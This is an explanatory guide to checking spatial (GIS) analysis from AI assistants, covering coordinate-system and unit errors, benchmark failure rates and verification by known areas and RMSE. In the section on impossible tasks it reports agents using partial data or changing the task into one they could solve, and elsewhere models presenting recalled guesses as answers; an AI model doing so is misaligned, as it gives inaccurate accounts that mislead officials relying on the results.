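# Checking the spatial analysis that AI assistants produce

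## How an AI assistant produces a spatial answer

Spatial analysis is data analysis that works with locations, such as measuring how far one thing lies from another, finding what falls inside a boundary, or calculating how much ground a forest covers. Analysts do most of it with a geographic information system (GIS), software that stores, analyses and draws data tied to places on the Earth. Planners, insurers and emergency services act on the results, and until recently they needed someone who knew the software to produce them. An AI assistant built on a large language model now accepts a spatial question in plain words and returns a number, a table or a map.

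An official in a county at about 40.7° north, with 400 schools and a limited budget for flood defences, might ask an assistant which schools lie inside the mapped flood zone or within 100 metres of it. The answer would decide which schools get money. Producing it takes perhaps half a dozen operations, which is few by professional standards. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 349 tasks from questions that working analysts had posted on a public forum, and its reference solutions needed 11.7 operations on average and as many as 43. The county's question still involves most of the steps where such work goes wrong.

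### From the request to the map

The assistant first needs layers. A layer is a table in which each row has a geometry as well as the usual columns. A school layer might have a point for each school, with its name and number of pupils, while a flood layer might have a polygon for each stretch of the flood zone. GIS users call points, lines and polygons vector data. The other main form is raster data, a grid of cells that each hold one value, such as the height of the ground or the expected depth of water. Some cells have no measurement, and the file marks them as NoData, often with an impossible number such as −9999. The expected water depth at a school on a NoData cell is unknown, so the school may still flood.

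In the United States the flood layer would probably come from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose maps, as Pothuri and colleagues note, underpin a national insurance programme with $1.3 trillion of coverage. The official may attach the files, or the assistant may find them. In *Development of AI geo-agents for retrieval, analysis, and visualization of spatial data*, Iwaniak and Kaczmarek (2025) built agents (language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools or running code), including one to retrieve raster data from a national collection. The choice of layer determines much of the answer before any calculation. A five-year-old school list lacks the schools that have opened since, and a superseded flood map puts the flood boundary in the wrong place for all 400 schools.

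A careful agent then inspects its data. *GISclaw* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent whose standing instructions require it to print the column names, the coordinate system and a few sample rows before it writes any analysis. Real tables have columns with names like "ACSHHBPOV", which means the poverty rate, and a model that has not inspected the data will guess what they mean. After that, the agent works in short rounds, writing a piece of Python code, running it and reading the output before deciding on the next piece.

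The next step is to put both layers in the same coordinate reference system (CRS), which defines the place on Earth that a pair of coordinates refers to and the units they use. School locations often come as longitude and latitude, in degrees, because GPS devices and web maps use them. The flood layer may use a local grid in metres. Converting degrees to metres requires a projection, a formula that turns the curved Earth into a flat map. Every projection distorts area, distance, shape or direction, according to *Projections*, a manual page for GeoPandas, an open-source Python library for vector data. Over a single county, though, a suitable local projection keeps the distortion small.

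Layers in different coordinate systems do not line up. If the schools are in degrees and the flood zone is in metres, a search for schools inside the zone cannot work, as the course text AutoGIS's *Map projections* shows with Finnish data. The software may still return an ordinary-looking number. The textbook chapter geocompx's *Reprojecting geographic data* computes the distance between two points that both stand for London, one in degrees and the other in metres on the British grid. The result is 559,715, with a warning. A subtler error is possible in GeoPandas, which has one command that converts coordinates from one system to another and a second that only changes the label saying which system they are in. If an assistant uses the second when it should convert, the schools' coordinates stay the same but are labelled with the wrong system.

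With both layers on a metric grid, the assistant can use GeoPandas to draw the buffer, a polygon covering all points within a given distance of a feature. The command takes the distance as a number without a unit, here 100, and uses the unit of the CRS, so 100 means 100 metres on a metric grid but 100 degrees in longitude and latitude.

Then the software tests each school against the buffered zone. The test uses a spatial predicate, which is the relation to check for between two features, such as "inside", "touches" or "within 100 metres". GeoPandas lists ten for joining two layers, and several differ only in how they treat edges. If the school layer holds building outlines rather than points, "within" is true only of a building completely inside the zone, while "intersects" also includes a building with only one corner inside it.

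The join produces a table of matches, the assistant counts the schools in it, and a plotting command colours them on a map. Each step reads the file that the previous step wrote, so a mistake in the second step also affects the map.

### Recalled, computed or drawn

The steps above apply only when the assistant runs a computation. An official who types the question into a chat window has no guarantee that any of them took place, because an assistant can produce something that reads like an answer in two other ways.

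The model can recall a figure from its training data, which includes many published numbers. Asked how many of the county's schools face flooding, it may answer "about 60" without opening a file. A recalled figure may well be right for a quantity that many people have published, such as the area of the county. But nobody has published the list of schools within 100 metres of this particular flood zone, so "about 60" is a guess. The answer comes with no working, so the official can only check whether the source, if the model names one, exists and gives that number.

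It can be impossible to tell from an answer alone whether an assistant recalled it or computed it. Pothuri and colleagues faced this difficulty when they built their test, because they took their problems from a public forum and the accepted solutions, which were on the web, might have been in any model's training data. They therefore kept each problem but applied it to different places, using data from six areas, including New York City and the Dutch Randstad, so that no published answer existed.

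A computed answer leaves much more behind in its run record, which consists of the inputs, code, tool calls, settings and intermediate files that the system saved during the analysis. Han and colleagues' agent gathers all its code into one script at the end, and Pothuri and colleagues' test harness logs every tool call with its arguments, its result and any error. With such a record, a colleague of the official can open the buffered zone in ordinary GIS software, measure whether the buffer extends 100 metres, look up a school that should be on the list, or rerun the whole script. Many assistants keep such a record but show it only when asked.

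The assistant can also generate a picture. An image model turns a description into pixels, so a request for "a map of schools at flood risk" will produce a river, a blue zone and a scatter of dots with no data layer behind them. The dots have no coordinates or names, and the river follows whatever course made the picture look right. Plotting real data also produces an image file, so the two can look equally professional, but somebody could redraw the plotted map from its data file. Without such a file, the only check is to compare the picture's coastlines, labels and positions with a real map by eye.

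One reply can mix all three. An assistant might compute the distances correctly from school coordinates that it typed in from memory, and the script would run without errors even if those coordinates were wrong. It therefore helps to check where each input came from, as well as the final number.

### Silent errors

Many mistakes in code stop the program. Python prints an error message, and the agent rewrites the line and tries again without the official knowing. A silent error is a mistake that lets the program run normally and produce plausible output. The agent gets no error message, so nothing prompts it to fix the mistake.

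In pilot experiments by Han and colleagues, models that wrote their code in a single pass often produced valid Python that got the geography wrong, for example by converting incorrectly between coordinate systems. The researchers then let the agent run its code and look at the results, which helps more when a wrong result looks odd than when it looks fine. *GeoContra* (Xiao, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) describes a task in Somerville, Massachusetts, that asked which walking paths cross the zones around water. The model's script ran and wrote its output file but never tested whether any path crossed a zone. Across the paper's experiments, code from one strong model ran to completion nearly twice as often as it passed the spatial checks.

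The school question offers at least three openings for such an error.

The first is a distance read in degrees. If both layers are still in longitude and latitude, a buffer of 100 means 100 degrees, more than a quarter of the way round the Earth, and all 400 schools fall inside it. Somebody would probably notice that. The error is more dangerous when the assistant enters 0.001 as a stand-in for 100 metres, on the basis that a degree is about 111 kilometres. That gives about 111 metres north or south, but only about 84 metres east or west at 40.7° north, because the lines of longitude draw together towards the poles. A school 95 metres east of the zone is then left off the list, and the map looks normal. GeoPandas prints a warning when it builds a buffer in degrees, as geocompx shows with a circle around London, but the program carries on, and the official may never open the log that contains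 the warning.

A spatial join can also drop schools from the results. When GeoPandas joins two layers, it keeps only the rows that found a match by default. A comment in the example notebook *A spatial join uses binary predicates* notes that the join "dropped anything that didn't intersect". If the official wanted a table of all 400 schools with a yes or no beside each, but the table has only 62 rows, 338 schools are missing. The software may have tested them and found them outside the zone, or some might have had no coordinates and so couldn't match. The table looks the same in both cases. A join can also duplicate schools, since one within reach of two separate flood polygons may get two rows and be counted twice in a count of rows.

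The third opening for error is the word "within". In everyday English, "within 100 metres of the flood zone" includes a school 40 metres outside the line. In GeoPandas, the predicate "within" means completely inside, while "dwithin" takes a distance. An assistant that uses "within" on the original zone, with no buffer, correctly lists every school inside the zone but omits those just outside it, which the official had added the 100 metres to protect.

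### What a check can establish

Checking an answer means comparing it with something, often a ground truth, which is the value accepted as correct for the purpose. The ground truth has its own source and uncertainty. The comparison also needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as correct, and the checker should set it before looking at the result.

Spatial results need some tolerance even when the software works correctly. GeoPandas approximates the rounded corners of a buffer with short straight lines, by default 16 to each quarter circle. On a 100-metre buffer, those lines fall up to 12 centimetres inside the true curve. A school 99.95 metres from a corner of the flood zone can therefore be wrongly left out of the buffer, although the uncertainty in the flood line itself is much larger than 12 centimetres.

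Suppose a surveyor measures 96 metres from one school to the edge of the zone, the assistant reports 97, and the county had set a tolerance of 2 metres. This agreement is good evidence that the one distance is right, and some evidence that the units and the coordinate system are correct. It does not show that the results for the other 399 schools are right, and if the surveyor and the assistant both used an outdated flood map, both distances have the same error. Matching totals are even weaker evidence, because an earlier study and the assistant may both find 62 schools but not the same ones.

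Researchers who test these systems face the same limits. Pothuri and colleagues score an agent by comparing its output file with a stored answer, using columns, a coordinate system and tolerances set in advance. A language model generated the stored answers. Three GIS experts then traced the steps by hand and found faults that automatic checks had missed, including a slope computed from heights on an unprojected grid. Xiao and colleagues mostly do without stored answers and count a result as spatially correct if the program runs and breaks none of a list of geographic rules. They acknowledge that this is "not a complete geographic oracle", because a result can obey every rule and still show an implausible pattern, and repairing the code cannot restore a hospital missing from the source map.

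Comparing an answer with a reference also cannot settle what the question meant. Pothuri and colleagues observe that a request for features inside a boundary leaves open whether a feature that touches the boundary counts. The official has to decide that, and also whether "school" means the main building, the whole site or a point at the front gate. Two assistants could interpret the request differently, each match a reference based on its own interpretation, and give the county different lists of schools to protect.

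## How often agents get spatial analysis wrong, and where

In July 2026 Pothuri and colleagues ran six language models as agents on their 349 forum tasks. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the correct file for 114 tasks, or 32.7%. Only 2.9% of its tool calls returned an error, so a run that finished without errors was poor evidence of a correct answer.

Other tests of spatial agents report success rates of 86%, 97% and 100%. Much of the difference comes from what each test counts as success, so a test's scoring rules matter as much as the percentage.

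### A test against stored answers

The forum was GIS Stack Exchange. Word filters and then a language model narrowed about 110,000 of its threads to roughly 2,000 that stated a reproducible spatial problem. The researchers dropped tasks that they could not solve from the available data, that did not need several steps, or that repeated the same sequence of operations. Each agent had the same 128 tools, from buffers and joins to drainage models, and could make up to 50 tool calls per task. It could not write its own code.

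Pothuri and colleagues score the output in two ways. Under the strict measure, a file passes only if it has the right coordinate system, geometry type and columns, and every value is within 0.01% of the stored answer. For a distance of 100 metres, that is one centimetre. A table with 399 of 400 schools right fails, and so does a distance of 97 metres where the reference has 96, although the county would accept it.

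The closeness score gives partial credit, from 0 for a missing file to 1 for full agreement. It measures both how closely the numbers and categories agree and how many shapes in each file have a counterpart in the other.

| Model | Correct outputs | Mean closeness, all tasks | Mean closeness, failed tasks (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7% | 0.663 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5% | 0.606 | 0.44 |
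| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.5% | 0.595 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 0.538 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 17.8% | 0.436 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.3% | 0.380 | 0.29 |

Gemini's average closeness of 0.663 overstates how close its wrong answers came, because it includes the tasks Gemini solved. If each solved task scores 1, the failed ones average (0.663 − 0.327) ÷ (1 − 0.327), or about 0.50. That average still mixes near misses with outputs that match nothing. Gemini solved only 19.0% of terrain tasks but reached a closeness of 0.628 on them, because long calculations on height grids often ran to the end and gave results just outside the tolerance.

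The official doesn't see the closeness score, and a file can look right whatever its score. In one task, Gemini had to draw a polygon around each hospital in the San Francisco Bay Area, covering the area within a kilometre that was nearer to that hospital than to any other. It made nine tool calls, got no errors and delivered a layer of polygons with a closeness score of 0.00.

### Where the runs went wrong

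Pothuri and colleagues sorted 1,381 failed runs by cause, and one run could have several. The most common cause, found in 28.3% of these runs, was a missing operation. In one task, Claude had to turn a Dutch land-cover raster into polygons on the national metric grid. It made a single call, which traced the polygons, but never reprojected the data, so the result was still in degrees. None of the six models passed that task.

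In another 18.4% of runs, the agent performed the right operations in the wrong order. Most often, it calculated slope from a height grid before changing the grid's cell size instead of after. The order matters because slope depends on the distance between neighbouring heights, and larger cells smooth out short steep banks. For the county, the equivalent mistake would be to draw the buffer before converting the flood zone from degrees to metres.

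In 13.4% of runs, the agent picked a tool whose name suited the task but which computed something else. Typically, it used a plain spatial join where the task needed a summarising join, which would give a school near two flood polygons a single row with a count of two. In 7.8% of runs, the error was inside a single call, such as a wrong parameter or formula. In 9.9%, the agent worked out much of the answer but never wrote the required file. In a further 14.1%, it performed every required operation in a valid order but still produced a wrong output, and the cause was not visible in the sequence of tools.

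Depending on the model, agents performed 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks, because missing one operation is enough to make the final file wrong.

GIS experts had also marked each task in advance with the traps it contained. Agents did worst on tasks with faulty geometry, such as polygons that overlap when they should only touch, or outlines that cross themselves. The six models together solved 15.2% of those, and 22.0% of tasks whose layers had mismatched coordinate systems. The second figure is close to the overall average of 23.8% largely because 244 of the 349 tasks had mismatched coordinate systems. The overall average implies a success rate of about 28% on tasks without mismatched coordinate systems, and also about 28% on tasks without faulty geometry, so faulty geometry was associated with a much larger drop. The models solved 24.1% of tasks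 with NoData cells and about 27% of tasks with ambiguous boundaries or mixed units, slightly better than average. Many tasks contained more than one trap, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

The delivered files more often had missing rows and wrong values than wrong shapes. Depending on the model, outputs lacked between 11% and 17% of the rows in the reference. If the county's correct list had 62 schools, an output with that rate of missing rows would leave out between seven and ten.

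However, part of the contrast with shapes comes from how the researchers measured them. A polygon counted as recovered if its overlap with the reference polygon was at least half of their combined area. A circle with a 75-metre radius drawn inside one with a 100-metre radius covers 56% of it, so a buffer a quarter too narrow could pass. Buffers are therefore still worth measuring, despite the good scores for geometry.

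### What to check first

These frequencies, along with how little effort each check needs, suggest an order for checking an agent's work. The order is an inference, because Pothuri and colleagues counted errors but did not test which checks catch them.

1. Check the rows. The county's table should hold 400 schools, each of them once. Counting them takes a minute and needs nothing except the output.
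2. Look for missing steps. The official, or a colleague who knows GIS, writes down the operations that the question requires and looks for each one in the run record. Conversion to a common coordinate system and repair of faulty polygons come first, given how badly agents did on tasks that needed them.
3. Check the order of the steps. Conversion and repair belong before any buffer, area or distance.
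4. Check the choice of tool, above all the type of join and the spatial predicate.
5. Check the numbers inside each call, such as the 100 for the buffer and the unit it is in.

The numbers come last only because the forum tasks usually stated them. When a request leaves out a value, the agent has to choose one, and Han and colleagues found that it may choose badly. In one flood task, the expert solution set the threshold at −200 centimetres to allow for future sea-level rise. All six models used zero and greatly overestimated the flooded area. In another task, the expert drew a 2,500-metre zone around each fire station, based on standards for response times. The models chose distances between 500 and 1,000 metres, which made the area without cover three to five times too large. An official who asks for schools "near" the flood zone should first check the distance the agent used.

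### Why other tests report far higher success

GPT-5.4 solved 22.9% of the forum tasks, but Han and colleagues report a 100% success rate for it on 50 tasks, each attempted three times. Three other models in their main set-up reached about 97%.

For one thing, the tasks were easier. They come from *GeoAnalystBench* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built mainly from published tutorials, and need 5.8 steps on average, about half as many as the forum tasks. Han and colleagues also gave their agents an expert's outline of the steps, which should help prevent the most common failure on the forum tasks. The one model they tested both ways succeeded on 47 of 50 tasks with the outline and 48 without it, though the outline did improve the quality of the work.

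Success here means roughly that the agent finished the analysis, which helps explain that result. GPT-5.4's perfect record includes the flood task on which every model used the wrong threshold. Its outputs averaged 0.562 out of 1 on a separate accuracy score, losing some points for maps without legends or with unsuitable colours.

Even the accuracy score can miss a wrong answer. For a file of points or polygons, Han and colleagues compare the number of features, the coordinate system and the column names with the expert's. A list of 62 wrong schools would get full marks if the right list also had 62. For tables, they add the correlation between the two sets of numbers. Correlation measures whether values rise and fall together, so it would still be perfect if the assistant gave every distance in feet in a column labelled in metres. The strict comparison by Pothuri and colleagues would fail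 both outputs.

Zhang and colleagues scored plans and code instead of results. In one part of their study, models listed the steps of an analysis without carrying them out. Up to 96% of the responses were valid, meaning they gave a usable list of steps that made sense for the task. This is evidence that a model can plan an analysis, but carrying out a sensible plan can still produce a wrong number.

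Zhang and colleagues scored code with CodeBLEU, which compares a script with an expert's in wording, structure and data flow. The best model reached 0.390. A script with a low score can still be correct, because a programmer can find the schools near a flood zone with several different functions and get the same list. A script that uses 1,000 where the expert's uses 100 can score high despite the error. Han and colleagues measured both code similarity and output accuracy. Of the six models in their main set-up, DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest code similarity but tied for the highest output accuracy.

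Another method has a language model compare the agent's steps with an expert's. Krechetova and Kochedykov (2025), in *GeoBenchX*, used a panel of three models for this, which can accept a different route to the same result. On 44 solutions that the researchers had also scored by hand, the three judges gave the same score as the humans in 91%, 86% and 82% of cases. The panel never looked at the final numbers, a limit that the researchers acknowledge. (GeoAgentBench, another benchmark, combines a comparison of steps with a model that judges the look of the map.)

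Some of the highest figures come from teams that tested their own systems. In *GeoJSON Agents*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 70 tasks at three levels of difficulty, all for a single file format. Their agent got 68 right (97%) when it wrote its own code and 60 when it could only call ready-made functions. The best general-purpose model without their system got 34. Han and colleagues cite a success rate of 86% on 110 tasks for GIS Copilot, an assistant that works inside the QGIS desktop software. An official can't tell from these percentages how often a table of schools would be correct in every row.

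### Questions an agent should refuse

Pothuri and colleagues made sure that the agents' tools could solve every task, so their results don't show what an agent does when the data cannot answer the question. *GeoBenchX* covers that case. Of its 202 tasks, 98 were impossible with the data and tools provided, and the agent had a special command for declining them.

The models that were better at declining impossible tasks tended to solve fewer of the possible ones. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly turned down 76% of the impossible tasks but solved only 21% of the possible ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the largest share of possible tasks, 53%, and turned down 37% of the impossible ones. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turned down 14% of the impossible tasks. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates themselves are out of date.

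Krechetova and Kochedykov told the agents to treat data as unavailable if it covered only part of the area in the question. Some agents used the partial data anyway, and others changed the task into one they could solve. If the county's flood map covered only the northern half of the county, an agent that used it anyway would list no schools in the southern half, and the table would look complete. It therefore helps to find out whether the data was sufficient to answer the question before checking how the agent used it.

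### How much weight the 32.7% can bear

The stored answers could be wrong. Claude Fable 5, which wrote them, was not one of the six models tested, but the three experts who reviewed its work are among the paper's authors. Pothuri and colleagues attribute 13.8% of the failed runs to tasks on which every model failed in the same way, which they take as a sign of a problem with the task. That is 190 runs, or about 32 tasks. Even if all 32 were faulty, removing them would hardly change the headline result, since Gemini would then have solved 114 of the remaining 317 tasks, or 36%.

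Some answers marked as failures may also have been acceptable. One task was to place a point inside each neighbourhood in the San Francisco Bay Area. DeepSeek placed its points before converting the coordinates, while the reference solution placed them afterwards, so their points differed. Both sets lay inside the neighbourhoods, as the task required, but DeepSeek's output scored 0.00. Pothuri and colleagues do not say how many such cases there were.

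Each model attempted each task only once. In the repeated tests by Han and colleagues, DeepSeek's map of likely mineral deposits scored 1, 3 and 5 out of 5 on three attempts at the same task, and scores on nine other tasks varied by less. A second attempt could easily erase Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Claude, but probably not its lead of 71 over GPT-OSS.

The county's question may also be easier than the average forum task. Gemini solved about 38% of the tasks in the two most similar groups, joins and overlays. In the most similar task, the models had to count the destinations within a mile of each of several points in Colorado, and all six got it right. That request gave the distance in metres, named the coordinate system for measuring and said that points exactly on the boundary counted. An official who is equally precise probably has a better than one in three chance of getting a correct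 answer, though one task is weak evidence for this.

Two further facts suggest that current assistants could do better. The agents in this test could only call tools, and Luo and colleagues had more success with agents that wrote code. The six models are also older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. Pothuri and colleagues plan to test new models as they appear, but their paper doesn't include results for them, or a score for Claude Fable 5, which wrote the answers. Newer models may well solve more than a third of the tasks, but we can't tell from these results how many more.

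## Comparing numbers with known values

The official cannot check the assistant's list of schools at risk against a correct one, because nobody has one. But the assistant's script can also calculate quantities that somebody has already measured, such as the county's area. If the script gets the area badly wrong, the same mistake has probably affected the list of schools.

### Choosing the quantity and the tolerance

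Comparing a result with a known value can only catch errors in steps that affect that result. A 100-metre buffer depends on the coordinate system and the units, and so does the county's computed area, so comparing that area with the known figure should reveal an error in either. Comparing the number of schools with the official register shows only whether the school file loaded completely, so the county's analysis needs both checks.

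The script should calculate the county's area with the same files, CRS and functions that it uses for the schools. The simplest way is to add a line that prints the area just before the line that draws the buffer. If the official asks for the area in a new chat, the assistant may use a different projection or recall the figure, so the answer can't be used to check the script.

The tolerance depends on how much error is acceptable for the decision. Suppose the county accepts an error of 2 metres in a 100-metre buffer, or 2%. Area grows with the square of length, so a 2% error in length produces an error of about 4% in area, and a computed area within 4% of the official one is good enough. A more careful official might choose an area tolerance of 1%, which corresponds to half a metre on the buffer.

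A much stricter tolerance would reject correct work. Pothuri and colleagues allow a difference of 0.01%, which suits two calculations from the same file. But an official area of 1,500 square kilometres can be off by 0.03% just from rounding to the nearest whole number. For counts, the tolerance can be zero if both counts refer to the same date.

The official then divides the computed value by the known one. If the ratio is outside the tolerance, its size often helps to identify the mistake. After fixing the mistake, the assistant should recalculate the area and regenerate the list of schools.

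Sometimes no published value fits. In *Verify, then Trust*, a conference talk on testing spatial assistants, Smyth (2026) recommends calculating the expected answers independently, with a database query or GeoPandas, and checking them by hand. One of the official's colleagues could do this for one town with five schools.

### A 100-metre buffer that reaches 76 metres

Most online maps use the Web Mercator projection. Its coordinates are in metres, so an assistant can easily mistake it for a suitable local grid. However, those metres match metres on the ground only at the equator.

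On the globe, the circle of latitude at φ degrees is shorter than the equator by a factor of cos φ. Web Mercator draws all these circles equally long. It therefore stretches east–west lengths by 1/cos φ, and it stretches north–south lengths by almost exactly the same factor so that small shapes look right:

- length on the map = length on the ground × 1/cos φ
- area on the map = area on the ground × 1/cos² φ

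At 40.7° north, cos φ is 0.758, so measured lengths are 1.32 times their true length and areas are 1.74 times their true size. A buffer of 100 map metres reaches 100 ÷ 1.32, or about 76 metres, on the ground. At 60° north, cos φ is 0.5, so the same buffer reaches 50 metres and areas are four times their true size.

The county would get no warning of this error, because GeoPandas warns about buffers in degrees and this one is in metres. Schools inside the flood zone stay on the list because the projection moves them and the zone together. But a school 90 metres outside the zone is 119 metres away on the map, so it is left off. If the correct list has 62 schools, the assistant might return 58, and nobody would find that number odd.

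To check the buffer, the official would need a tool that measures distance over the curved Earth. A ruler on the same map that works in Web Mercator metres is stretched by the same factor as the buffer, so it will still show 100 metres.

You can spot the error by checking the county's area. Suppose the official figure is 1,500 square kilometres and the script prints 2,610, which is 1.74 times as large. The square root of 1.74 is 1.32, and 1 ÷ 1.32 is 0.758, the cosine of 40.7°. Since that is the county's latitude, Web Mercator is almost certainly the cause. The match won't be exact, because the area factor rises from about 1.73 to 1.75 across a county that measures 40 kilometres from south to north. After the assistant converts the layers to a local grid, the area should be within 1% of 1,500 square kilometres.

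However, the county boundary and the flood zone are separate layers. If the flood file is labeled with the wrong coordinate system, the flood zone can be in the wrong place or the wrong size even when the county's area is right. Checking a known value from the flood layer itself, such as the area of a lake it contains, can catch some of these errors.

### Other telltale ratios

Mistakes with units also multiply every result by a fixed number. The table gives the computed value divided by the known value.

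| Mistake | Ratio for lengths | Ratio for areas |
|---|---|---|
| Feet labelled as metres | 3.28 | 10.76 |
| Metres labelled as feet | 0.305 | 0.093 |
| Kilometres labelled as miles (and square kilometres as square miles) | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| Acres labelled as hectares | – | 2.47 |
| Hectares labelled as acres | – | 0.405 |
| Web Mercator metres at 40.7° | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| Degrees labelled as metres at 40.7° | 1/111,000 north–south, 1/84,500 east–west | about 1 in 9.4 billion |

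With the last mistake, the county of 1,500 square kilometres would have an area of 0.16.

In London, a length that is about 1.6 times too long could have either of two causes. Web Mercator makes lengths 1.606 times too long at that latitude (51.5° north), and reporting kilometres as miles makes them 1.609 times too long. Checking areas doesn't distinguish the two errors either, because the areas are 2.58 and 2.59 times too large. Repeating the measurement much closer to the equator or much further from it does, because only the Web Mercator ratio changes with latitude.

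It also helps to compare several areas, such as the county's townships. If they are all 1.74 times too large, the cause is the projection or the unit. If eleven match and the twelfth is 30% too small, the data for that township is probably incomplete.

### Test data for distances and conversions

An assistant that writes its own code sometimes writes its own distance formula, usually one that treats the Earth as a sphere. Because the Earth is slightly flattened, this formula can be wrong by about half a percent, which is 50 centimetres over 100 metres and 5 kilometres over 1,000 kilometres.

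Karney's *Test set for geodesics* (2010) can be used to check such a formula. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on the Earth's surface. The free file contains 500,000 geodesics, calculated for WGS84, the model of the Earth's shape that GPS uses. Each line gives the latitude and longitude of both ends and the distance between them in metres, along with directions and an area. A fifth of the paths are random, and the rest are special cases in groups of 50,000, including very short paths, paths that start near a pole and paths between almost opposite points on the globe.

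To use it, someone gives the assistant's distance function a few hundred pairs of points and compares the results with the distance column. For the county, the short paths matter most. A good function should agree to within a millimetre, while one that treats the Earth as a sphere will be off by up to half a percent. The developers of the desktop program QGIS check their distance code this way, with an automatic test that reads a file of such paths.

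Test data also exist for converting between coordinate systems. A companion file, *Test data for the transverse Mercator projection* (2009), lists the latitude, longitude and grid position in metres of 287,000 points. UTM, a worldwide family of local grids, uses this projection. Unlike Web Mercator, the transverse version distorts very little near its central line.

A wider set of tests comes from the oil and gas industry, where a wrong coordinate system can put a well in the wrong place. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) describes the tests in its *Geospatial Integrity of Geoscience Software (GIGS) Guidance Note* (2011), now in version 2.00. GIGS includes data files that test a program's coordinate conversions and checklists about how the program handles coordinate systems. It gives a score for each series of tests. IOGP offers the tests free after registration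 and keeps the data consistent with the EPSG registry, the standard catalogue of coordinate systems.

All of these files test software. GeoPandas and QGIS probably do well on them, but an assistant can still get wrong distances from a correct buffer function by using it in Web Mercator. The files are most useful to someone who is choosing a system for many analyses, or whose assistant has written its own geometry code. Someone checking a single list of schools would do better to spend ten minutes comparing the county's computed area with the known figure.

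### Checking positions

The list of schools also depends on where the assistant places each school. If the school file has only addresses, the assistant has to convert them to coordinates (geocoding), and the resulting points may be tens of metres from the buildings.

The usual measure of such errors is the root mean square error (RMSE). For each of n points, take the difference between the tested and the true position, east–west (Δx) and north–south (Δy):

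RMSE = √[ Σ(Δx² + Δy²) ÷ n ]

Suppose that a surveyor visits four schools and finds these differences, in metres:

| School | East–west | North–south | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 25 |
| B | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | −3 | 9 |
| D | −5 | 0 | 25 |

The squares add up to 64. Dividing by four gives 16, and the square root of 16 is 4, so the RMSE is 4 metres. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If a fifth school is 200 metres from its true position, the RMSE rises to about 90 metres, even though the other four errors are unchanged. The individual errors should therefore always appear alongside the RMSE.

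If the points for all the schools are off by a similar distance in the same direction, the cause is probably a mismatch between two coordinate systems. The assistant can correct this for every school at once.

*Geospatial Positioning Accuracy Standards, Part 3* (Federal Geographic Data Committee, 1998) sets out the US National Standard for Spatial Data Accuracy (NSSDA), which uses the RMSE to state how accurate a map is. The standard multiplies the RMSE by 1.7308 to get the distance within which 95% of the errors should fall. This factor assumes that the east-west and north-south errors follow bell curves of equal width, with any constant offset already removed. The share of points with an error larger than r is then e^(−r²/RMSE²), which drops to 5% at 1.7308 times the RMSE. For the four schools, that distance is 6.9 metres.

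FGDC works through an example with 25 road junctions on a map of Crider, Kentucky. The RMSE is 20.07 feet, so the 95% distance is 35 feet, and one junction is off by more than that. (A label in the table gives the factor as 2.4477, which would make the result 49 feet. That factor belongs to the error along a single axis, so anyone who copies the label into a script gets the wrong answer.)

The NSSDA requires at least 20 check points, with true positions from an independent and more accurate source, such as the government's network of surveyed control points or a GPS survey. The points have to be easy to identify both in the data and on the ground, like a right-angled road junction. A school is a poor check point unless it is clear which part of the site its position refers to. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, so users decide what they need.

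The American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing (ASPRS, 2024) approved the current edition of its standard, Edition 2, Version 2, on 28 June 2024. This edition raises the minimum number of checkpoints from 20 to 30 and sets a maximum of 120 for large projects. ASPRS traces the old minimum to a 1947 standard and justifies the new one by the central limit theorem, according to which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. The figure of 30 is a common rule of thumb and isn't part of the theorem.

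The edition also drops the 95% distance and keeps only the RMSE, because reporting two figures for the same errors had confused people. The checkpoints have to be at least twice as accurate as the data should be, and their own error now counts in the result. If the schools' RMSE is 4 metres and the survey's is 1.5 metres, the reported accuracy is √(4² + 1.5²), or 4.3 metres.

An RMSE of 4 metres is harmless for a county school 300 metres from the flood zone, but it could change the answer for one at 98 metres, so the official should check such cases individually.

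### Figures that a model recalls

An assistant may also skip geocoding and supply coordinates from memory. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked two models 100 times each for the position of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck. The RMSE was 268 metres for GPT-4o and 317 metres for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They had asked for six decimal places, a precision of about 11 centimetres.

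Gemini's answers varied by less than 20 metres in each direction, around a point 316 metres north of the monument. Someone who asked five times and got nearly the same answer each time would have had good reason to trust it, even though it was wrong. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that more famous sights to the north biased the estimates in that direction.

Löw and Krisp (2025), in *Right and wrong*, found a similar bias towards city centres. They asked ChatGPT for sights in ten European cities and compared its coordinates with OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. The average error was about 1.3 kilometres, and city averages ranged from 394 metres in Amsterdam to 3.3 kilometres in Leeds. In seven of the ten cities, ChatGPT placed the sights closer to the centre, on average, than they really are. The true average error may be larger, because Löw and Krisp left out 24 of the 202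 sights after finding no reference position for them. Some of these sights just had mistranslated names, but others may not have been in the city at all. With at most 30 sights per city, the results are only weak evidence that ChatGPT is more accurate in some cities than in others.

Errors can be even larger. In *Coordinates from Context* (2025), the open-weight model Qwen 72B missed by an average of 326 kilometres when it had to place locations from memory.

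When Abbasi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the elevation of 840 points across Austria, its answers were 114 metres too low on average, and some were off by more than a kilometre. These errors are too large for a flood analysis that depends on differences of a metre.

The accuracy of a model's distances depends on the information it is given. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) gave 14 models pairs of coordinates and asked them for the distance between the points, without tools. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9%, an average error of about 0.1%, and the average score across all 14 models was roughly 80%. But the points were cities, often thousands of kilometres apart, and an error of 0.1% is more than 2 kilometres over the 2,280 kilometres in one sample question. Truong and colleagues also calculated their reference answers on a sphere, so those answers can differ from the true distances by more than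 0.1%. When asked which city lies at a given point, the best model was right 23% of the time.

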